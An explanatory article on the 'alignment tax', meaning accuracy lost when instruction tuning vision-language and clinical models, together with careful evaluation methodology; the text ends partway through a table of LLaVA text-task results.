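# The alignment tax in vision-language and clinical models: does instruction tuning cost accuracy?

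## What instruction tuning does and what "alignment tax" means

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to do what a person asks. Before it, a model has only learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Some researchers have found that tuning also makes a model worse at tasks it could do before. They call this loss the alignment tax, where "alignment" means getting a model to act as people intend.

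The loss matters for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, and for clinical models, which do medical work. People use both for questions that have right answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A tuned model is nearly always more pleasant to use, but it may read the X-ray less accurately.

### From a base model to a tuned one

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a neural network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back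 to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French, which would be a reasonable continuation of a page of writing exercises.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the responses.

Preference tuning follows SFT and relies on comparisons between answers. The contractors ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that outputs one number estimating how much people would like a response. They then used reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train the SFT model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original SFT model. They called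 the finished models InstructGPT.

Many developers now use a simpler method for the preference stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train directly on pairs of answers with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

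Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the answer they rejected. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. $g$ measures how much likelier an answer has become since preference tuning began. The difference between the two values of $g$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, is the margin by which the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns that margin into an estimated probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs in the preference dataset. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero, $\sigma$ gives one half, and the loss on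 every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift in probabilities produces a wide margin, so the loss flattens out while the model is still close to the reference.

The formula comes from the same goal that PPO pursues: maximize reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of distance from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution,

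$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the standard model of human choice here, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the DPO loss is what remains.

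Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. The loss matters for the alignment tax because it has no term for whether the model keeps other abilities, such as translating French or adding up a column of figures. Only the reference model limits how far the model drifts, and it is used only on the answers in the preference dataset.

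### How a VLM or a clinical model is put together

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, one of the simplest examples. Its image encoder, an existing network called CLIP, turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. The connector, a single matrix $W$, converts those vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processes them alongside the words of the question and writes an answer. Other designs use more elaborate connectors.

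Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions, so that the language model could use the image features. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, they updated both the connector and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates supplied as text, without seeing the images. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout.

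Accounts differ on which parts of a model the developer updated, even for LLaVA. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes most of the language model as frozen throughout. The original paper describes the language model's weights as changing in the second stage, and *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) agrees. This matters because, if the weights change, training on images can overwrite some of what the model learned about text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even if the weights are frozen, the image vectors work like an extra prompt and can alter how the model responds.

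Clinical models usually start from a general model. Developers may continue pretraining on medical text, such as journal articles or patient notes, then fine-tune on medical questions with answers, and perhaps add preference tuning on clinicians' judgements. They train medical VLMs the same way, using scans and reports. Some clinical models get no medical training, and the hospital just writes a careful prompt for a general chat model. Because of this variety, "before tuning" can refer to different stages. A medical model can gain accuracy from the medical text and lose some from the conversational tuning, and comparing the first model with the last shows only the net result.

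### Where the term came from

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap, in any kind of cost, between an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants and one that is merely competent. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry still uses the term for every additional cost of making an AI aligned, and its reading list includes a 2017 article by Yudkowsky about added development time.

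Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, brought the term "alignment tax" into experimental work on language models. They tested a long prompt containing 14 made-up conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and also trained a version of the model to behave as if the prompt were there, but they did not measure instruction tuning. On Python coding problems, the prompt lowered the performance of small models and improved that of the two largest. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, although changing the test's formatting affected scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

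Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, later divided the costs of alignment into three kinds in an essay, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Development taxes are the money and effort that alignment takes, time-to-deployment taxes are the delay it causes, and performance taxes are drops in what the model can do. Performance taxes are the kind that matters for tuned VLMs and clinical models.

### The formula and its sign

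The tax on a task is performance before tuning minus performance after:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a fixed test and $\theta$ is the model's weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for safety training. A positive tax is a loss, and a negative tax is a gain, which Askell and colleagues called a bonus. Results tables often list the change as after minus before, so a loss appears there as a negative number.

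The measured alignment tax also depends on the starting model. Sun and colleagues define the starting point as a pretrained model, but they run their experiments on versions of Qwen and Llama that had already been instruction-tuned. Their numbers therefore measure the alignment tax of an extra round of safety training.

For VLMs, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo*, wrote a version that adds up the loss over $n$ tasks:

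$$\Delta P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( P_{T_i}(f_{\text{LLM}}) - P_{T_i}(f_{\text{MLLM}}) \right)$$

$P_{T_i}$ is the score on task $i$, $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is the text-only language model, and $f_{\text{MLLM}}$ is the multimodal model built on it. The text-only model cannot process images, so the sum is meaningful only for tasks that both models can attempt.

Leike suggests measuring the tax instead by the extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to its old score. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This is a sensible measure, but the drop in benchmark points is much easier to obtain.

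### The InstructGPT regressions

The first well-known measurement of the tax from tuning with human feedback came with InstructGPT in 2022. The models and training recipe are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its tuned versions on public benchmarks, and several scores fell. The table gives scores on four benchmarks for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting and arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the last benchmark tests translation from French to English. "PPO" is the plain reinforcement learning version, and "PPO-ptx" also mixes in pretraining data. Zero-shot prompts contain no worked examples, while few-shot prompts contain several.

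| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Tax, PPO | Tax, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 17.8 | −0.2 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
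| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |

F1 and BLEU both measure the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can lose points. Something like this seems to have happened on DROP. SFT lowered the zero-shot score by almost 12 points, but with a few examples in the prompt, the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3. This suggests that it could still do the task but needed to be shown the form of the answer. Examples also helped the PPO model, but it stayed well behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2, DROP and translation.

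The difference between the SFT and PPO columns in the table doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because the PPO models started from a different SFT run. The SFT model in the table trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data), while the run used to start the PPO models lasted two epochs and already included 10% pretraining data.

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the quantity that PPO maximizes:

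$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first part is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The second part rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text. Each update combined a step towards higher reward with a step on text from GPT-3's original training data. There were eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, and $\gamma$ was set to 27.8. This procedure doubled the training time.

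It worked well on most benchmarks. The few-shot loss on SQuADv2 disappeared, the translation loss shrank from 13.4 points to 3.2, and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. Zero-shot performance on DROP hardly recovered. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger drift penalty on the smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, but raising $\beta$ to 100 times its default did not undo the regressions.

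Tuning also raised the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25% for GPT-3 to 69% for PPO-ptx under the standard question-and-answer prompt. This gain counts as a tax of −44 points.

These figures also show that the summed formula can hide a loss on one task behind a gain on another. Over the four few-shot rows, the total tax is about 42 points for PPO and 2 for PPO-ptx, but the PPO-ptx total includes a 3-point loss in translation offset by a 3-point gain on HellaSwag. The formula also adds BLEU, F1 and percentages as though they were one unit. For anyone who needs the model for translation, the translation row is more useful than the total.

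### Accuracy and usability are separate quantities

Task accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that a model gets right. Usability is how well its responses serve the person asking, and researchers measure it through instruction following, human preference or, in medicine, clinicians' ratings. The InstructGPT results show that a model can be better on one measure and worse on the other. Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, but the smaller model scored lower on few-shot SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test (58.3 versus 69.8).

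Mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the few-shot benchmark losses but made little difference to contractors' preferences. A developer who tracked only preference ratings would have missed both the losses and the recovery, which is a second reason to keep benchmark accuracy and preference ratings separate.

The kinds of requests people make are part of the explanation. Contractors labeled about 57% of the requests from OpenAI's customers as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, which is mostly what benchmarks test. Leike makes the related point that standard benchmarks don't measure the gain in usability, which was large for most uses.

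The two standards overlap. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained invented information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%), which is an improvement by either standard. But a clinician may give a high rating to a clear, well-organized report that misses a tumour, and a correct one-word answer can be nearly useless on a ward.

The term "alignment tax" can refer to different measurements. Chen and colleagues use it mainly for a loss of politeness, in which VLMs trained on terse annotations gave curt, badly formatted replies. Such replies make a model less usable, but its answers about images can still become more accurate.

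## Choosing the comparison and making it fair

The meaning of a reported alignment tax depends on which two models the researchers compared and how they tested each one. A poor choice of models or tests can make instruction tuning appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't, or hide a real loss.

### Four comparisons with one name

| Comparison | What a lower score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
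| Base model against its instruction-tuned version | Tuning as a whole cost accuracy on this task | Which stage of tuning did it |
| Language model against the VLM built on it | Training on images cost accuracy on text | Anything about images, which the language model cannot take as input |
| General model against its medical version | Medical training cost accuracy | Whether the medical text or the conversational data did it |
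| Supervised model against its preference-tuned version | Preference tuning cost accuracy | Any loss that SFT had already caused |

Comparing a base model with its tuned version comes closest to the original meaning of the alignment tax. Other comparisons are easy to misread because the starting model may already have had some tuning. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, was already a chat model before Liu and colleagues added images. Comparing LLaVA with Vicuna therefore measures any accuracy lost to the visual training, while comparing it with Llama, the base model Vicuna was tuned from, also includes any accuracy lost to the chat tuning.

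For the preference stage, both models should come from the same SFT run, which the InstructGPT models in the results table did not.

A hospital choosing between two models can compare them directly. To find out whether a particular stage of training reduced accuracy, a researcher needs the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from just before and just after that stage, which developers often don't release.

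### Gains that hide losses

These invented figures give the percentage of correct answers from a medical VLM before and after instruction tuning.

| Task (invented figures) | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding fractures on X-rays | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Medical exam questions | 60 | 67 | −7 |
| Questions about patient notes | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Total | 210 | 210 | 0 |

The total tax is zero even though the model now gets 12 more X-rays wrong in every hundred. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, lists hiding such losses among the known weaknesses of aggregate scores.

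The same thing can happen inside a single task. The exam score could rise from 60 to 67 because the model gained seven answers and lost none, or because it gained 20 and lost 13. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count individual questions. Their forgetting score $F$ is the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong after. Their backward transfer score $B$ is the share that went from wrong to right. The ordinary tax is the difference:

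$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = F - B$$

Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, instruction tuning usually improved performance in mathematics but also caused some forgetting, which was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge.

Lucky guesses complicate the count on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. Each lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ got $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. They multiply this by the error rate after training to estimate how much forgetting is due to chance, and subtract the result from $F$:

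$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

This correction is probably too small, because it treats the questions a model guesses on before training as no harder than average afterwards. Under the guessing assumption, a model with 80% accuracy on a four-option test knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it guesses afresh in a second run, 5% of all questions will flip from right to wrong (26.7% × ¼ × ¾) although the model hasn't changed, but the formula subtracts only 1.3 points. Running the untuned model twice with random sampling switched on gives a more direct estimate of this noise.

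### Prompts and examples

Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as its answer. The models' rankings also changed, with an average correlation between templates of only 0.30 for the four open models.

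When another language model read the full replies and marked them against the answer key, that correlation rose to 0.92, and Gemma-2's scores had a standard deviation of half a point. So most of the instability came from the scoring. However, all seven models were already instruction-tuned, so these results may not carry over to base models. If a gap between two models shrinks or reverses when the prompt is paraphrased, that indicates a problem with the prompt.

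The number of worked examples in the prompt also matters. A base model may not answer with a single letter when one is expected, and a tuned model may surround a correct answer with a paragraph of explanation. A few examples show either model the expected form. If a loss is large with no examples and disappears with three, as InstructGPT's did on DROP after SFT, the model probably still has the ability.

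Harmon and colleagues gave examples only to their base models, purely to teach the format. This is reasonable for measuring a model's knowledge, although the examples may also improve the content of its answers.

### Reading and grading the answer

Scoring software often determines a model's answer by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, at the first position of the reply. This method always returns an answer, even if the model was about to write something else. *My Answer is C* (2024), an early study of the problem, found that the first-position choice disagreed with the written answer more than 60% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat, which is now an old model.

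Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, give an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question. In one example it put almost all its probability on "A" and about five trillionths on the five permitted numbers combined. The software still rescaled those five probabilities to add up to one and returned a forecast.

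Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts scored 0.49 at predicting which questions the reader would get right, where 0.5 is chance. Starting the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probability on all permitted answers before rescaling, and treating a median total below one half as a warning. This check takes little compute and requires no answer key, but it doesn't show whether the score is wrong. In another of their tests, rescaled scores were still informative when the permitted answers had almost no probability.

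Extracting the answer from a written reply can also fail. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code gave a numerical answer when the software expected the letter beside it, or put the answer inside a Python program. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that some extraction rules take an answer from a model's intermediate reasoning instead of its final answer. For multimodal models, *Promptception* (2025) uses a pattern search first, then uses GPT-4o mini to read any reply the search couldn't resolve, and marks replies that remain unresolved as wrong.

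Marking unreadable replies wrong is fair if a hospital's software would also fail to read them. But researchers should report how many replies were unreadable, because this often explains a sudden drop in scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs averaged 76.2% and 76.4%, and the third averaged 68.7%. The requested answer line was missing from 41% of the third run's replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

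The grader, which marks the extracted answer as correct or incorrect, can also create a gap between the two models' scores. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points on a mathematics test under a standard grader, but by 0.8 points under a grader that handles mathematical notation better. The simplest check is to save the replies and grade them again by another method.

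Using a language model as the grader fixes many of these errors but adds a new source of variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent sets of instructions on judges choosing the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini chose the same reply under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing the better reply is harder than checking an answer against a key. When checking answers against a key, Hua and colleagues got nearly identical accuracies from two different judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues for measuring a judge's sensitivity to its instructions rather than assuming it is small, which seems right, especially for open-ended medical answers.

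### Sampling and leaked questions

A model's score also depends on how many answers it may give and how random they are. Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. By that standard, random guessing on a four-option test would score over 99%. They also sampled the base models with a method that tries several different opening words, but used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models. Most of the base models beat their tuned versions on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculation, but the better sampling method may explain some of that lead.

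Whether a model gets one attempt or many matters because tuning often concentrates its probability on fewer answers, an effect called sharpening. Sharpening can raise accuracy on the first attempt but reduce the number of problems the model solves within 20 attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) examines this tradeoff in tasks that take a model many steps, and reports a loss even after reinforcement learning on a single domain.

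Sampling can also make up for missing training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that favours a base model's more likely answers and matches a leading reinforcement learning method on single attempts at reasoning problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the sampling method beats ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task fairly well.

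Such differences are common in published comparisons. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that papers on reasoning models had no standard for randomness settings, reply length, number of runs or testing software. If the accuracy gap changes with the number of attempts or the length limit, that is a sign of a sampling problem. Very short limits are worth checking for because they cut off models that reason at length before answering.

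Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. If only the tuned model has seen them, a real loss of accuracy may not show in its score. The usual sign is that accuracy falls sharply on altered questions. Munjal and colleagues found that the accuracy of the tuned version of Kimi-K2, a very large model, fell from 94.2% to 76.3% on problems that researchers had rewritten so that memorized solutions would fail. This is only weak evidence of contamination, because the rewritten problems may be harder. It would be stronger if the base model's accuracy had fallen by much less.

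### Chance

Both models answer the same questions, so the useful quantity is the uncertainty of the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question. If $b$ questions flip from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, out of $n$, the standard error of the tax is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, on a test of 272 questions, a tuned model misses 20 that the original model got right and gets 12 right that the original missed. The tax is 2.9 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 7, which makes the result a statistical tie. Treating the two scores as unrelated samples would almost double the standard error, to 3.9 points if accuracy is around 70%. When about 12% of answers change between right and wrong, as here, a test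 needs roughly 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss, and many medical tests are much smaller.

Questions about the same patient or scan are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the result look too certain. Testing many datasets can also produce false positives. With 20 datasets and no real differences, about one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles both problems and calculates how many questions a test needs.

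None of this accounts for variation between training runs. The three runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change in data or method that the researchers tried. It therefore takes several runs to show that a training method causes losses, because a single checkpoint can only show that one model lost accuracy.

### Medical models against the models they came from

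The most careful application of these rules to medicine is *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025). It compares each of ten medical language models and two medical VLMs with the general model it was adapted from. The language models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and include Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM. The VLMs are LLaVA-Med, built on LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo, built on Open-Flamingo.

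Jeong and colleagues call every starting model a "base model", but five of the ten text models started from a version that was already instruction-tuned. The study therefore measures the effect of medical training, and only some of its comparisons include the step from base model to chat model.

For each model, they tried 110 prompts on validation questions, combining 11 formats with 10 sets of three examples, and used the best one on the test. For a few medical models whose developers recommend a format, they kept that format and varied only the examples. To compare two models, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and declared a win or loss only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. They also removed duplicated questions from one image dataset, and left medical models out of comparisons on exam datasets that those models had trained on.

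The table gives the medical models' results as percentages of all model-dataset pairs. In the last column, the researchers used the medical model's best prompt for both models and counted any higher score as a win.

| Questions | No examples: win / tie / loss | Three examples: win / tie / loss | Wins with shared prompt and no ties (no examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 74.2 |
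| Clinical notes | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Medical images | 6.3 / 75.0 / 18.8 | 6.3 / 81.3 / 12.5 | 62.5 |

The last column makes medical training look like a clear success, while the others suggest that it usually did nothing or made things worse. Part of the jump would appear even if the training had no effect, because two equally good models that can't tie will each win about half the time. The 62.5% on images is therefore close to chance.

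However, the shared prompt also distorted the comparison by itself. Even with statistical testing, it raised Clinical-Camel-70B's win rate on medical knowledge from 0% to 54.5% and cut its loss rate from 36.4% to zero. On one of these tests, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in their examples and in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Medical VLMs are also sensitive to prompts.

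Many of the losses were failures to give a readable answer rather than signs of lost medical ability. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the tests and allowed the models to output only an answer letter, the loss rate on medical knowledge questions with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while the win rate hardly moved. The clearest case is BioMedGPT-LM-7B. On clinical notes without examples, it lost on every dataset when it could write freely, but won on half of them when it could only pick a letter.

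Some losses do look like a trade between abilities. BioMistral-7B, trained further on PubMed articles, never did worse than its starting model on medical knowledge. On clinical notes, it did worse on half the datasets without examples in the prompt and on two of three with them. A trade is plausible because journal articles look very little like a doctor's notes, but letter-only scoring didn't eliminate the losses, and their cause is still unknown.

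The biggest successes also need careful interpretation. With no examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B won on 87.5% and 75% of the clinical-note datasets. Both were trained on conversational data starting from Llama-2-70B, which had no instruction tuning, so they may have won because they had learned to answer questions at all. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none of the datasets and lost on two of three, while Med42-v1 still won on two of three. This is not a clean test of that explanation, because the datasets with the longest notes had no room for examples and were excluded.

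Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task itself before testing. The medical language models then won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. The medical VLMs won and lost equally often. Training on medical text therefore gave the language models a small advantage on exam questions and almost none on notes.

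The study covers only questions with fixed answers, and its models are now old. Its image results come from two VLMs, and five of the eight image datasets had only 25 test questions each, which leaves many of those ties inconclusive. The study remains useful because it shows that the method of comparison can reverse the conclusion.

### Letting a model practise first

Even the best prompt may not be enough for a model that was not trained on tasks of that form. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, train every model on the task before scoring it, using two stages of reinforcement learning. The model first trains on one or a few questions with known answers, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 replies to each question and is rewarded for those that match the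 most common answer.

Wang and Heckel applied this to MIMIC-CDM, a set of real hospital cases with four possible diagnoses. Each prompt contained the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. The model had to put its diagnosis in a marked box, and the software accepted only an exact match. For the first stage, they used four labelled cases, one per diagnosis.

Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. Its starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing, which almost certainly reflects a problem other than a lack of medical knowledge, and practice with the format is the obvious remedy. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached accuracy comparable to that of doctors in an earlier study.

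At least one small model needed the labelled cases. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained without the first stage, it learned to give consistent answers by answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its accuracy was 25% because Wang and Heckel average accuracy across the four diagnoses.

Practice also changed comparisons between base and tuned models in mathematics. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points higher than the base model in published scores, but nearly all of that lead was gone after practice. Models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. The published scores came from different papers with different test settings, so uniform testing may explain part of the change.

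An unfamiliar format can hide an alignment tax in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a base model scores 40% and its tuned version 60%, but with practice the base model reaches 65% and the tuned version 62%. The apparent 20-point gain hid a 3-point loss. Wang and Heckel did not compare a base model with its own tuned version on MIMIC-CDM, and MedGemma-3-4B was already instruction-tuned. Its 17-point rise shows that tuned models can also be unfamiliar with a task.

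Practice changes the model's weights, so the higher score may reflect new learning as well as old ability. Wang and Heckel also scored the models on the same cases used for practice. On a mathematics test, they checked whether this mattered by using half the questions for practice and scoring the models on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. They report no such check for the hospital cases. The score without practice is more relevant to a hospital that plans to use a model as it comes, but the score after practice is better evidence on whether tuning destroyed knowledge the model had.

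### A checklist

1. Compare versions of the same model from just before and just after the training in question, and state what changed between them.
2. Choose a prompt for each model separately, with equal effort, on questions outside the test. Report results with and without examples.
3. Report how many replies the software couldn't read, for both models. If it scores only permitted answers, report how much probability they had.
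4. Grade the saved replies by a second method, and read some of the questions that flipped.
5. Use the same sampling method, number of attempts and length limit for both models.
6. Check that neither model trained on the test questions, or repeat the comparison on new ones.
7. Give each task its own score, with the number of questions lost and gained and a 95% interval for the difference. Correct for the number of tests.
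8. Before blaming a training method, repeat the training with several random seeds.
9. If the base model scores near or below chance, let both models practise the format and test them again.

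## Checking a vision-language model for lost text and classification ability

A vision-language model needs separate tests for two possible losses. The language model may get worse at questions that contain no image after it is trained on images, and the finished vision-language model may classify images less accurately than the image encoder inside it.

Researchers can test for lost text ability by comparing the original language model with the VLM built on it. They can extract the language model's weights from the VLM, load them as an ordinary text model, and give this model and the original the same questions using the same software. This works because the language part of a VLM like LLaVA is still a complete language model.

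You can test classification by giving the VLM and its image encoder the same pictures and list of classes. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which also has a text encoder. The two were trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a guinea pig" and choosing the closest. LLaVA doesn't keep the text encoder, so it has to write the name of the class instead. If LLaVA scores lower than CLIP, the gap shows how much of the encoder's accuracy is lost in LLaVA's answers. This loss isn't strictly an alignment tax, because the language model couldn't classify images to begin with.

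### LLaVA on eight text tasks

In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran the text test on three LLaVA models. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 start from Vicuna-1.5, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral starts from Mistral-7B. Both language models were already instruction-tuned. The prompts contained eight worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and none otherwise.

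The table gives each original model's score in percent and the tax after visual training. Positive numbers are losses.

| Task | Mistral | Tax, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | Vicuna | Tax, LLaVA-1.5 | Tax, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 66.0 | 6.3 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 1.2 | 48.6 | −0.7 | −3.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.8 | −5.3 | 59.9 | −8.5 | −9.8 |
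| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 73.7 | 2.5 | 70.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.3 | 3.1 | 75.5 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 46.1 | 1.5 | 41.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.6 | 4.2 | 33.0 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
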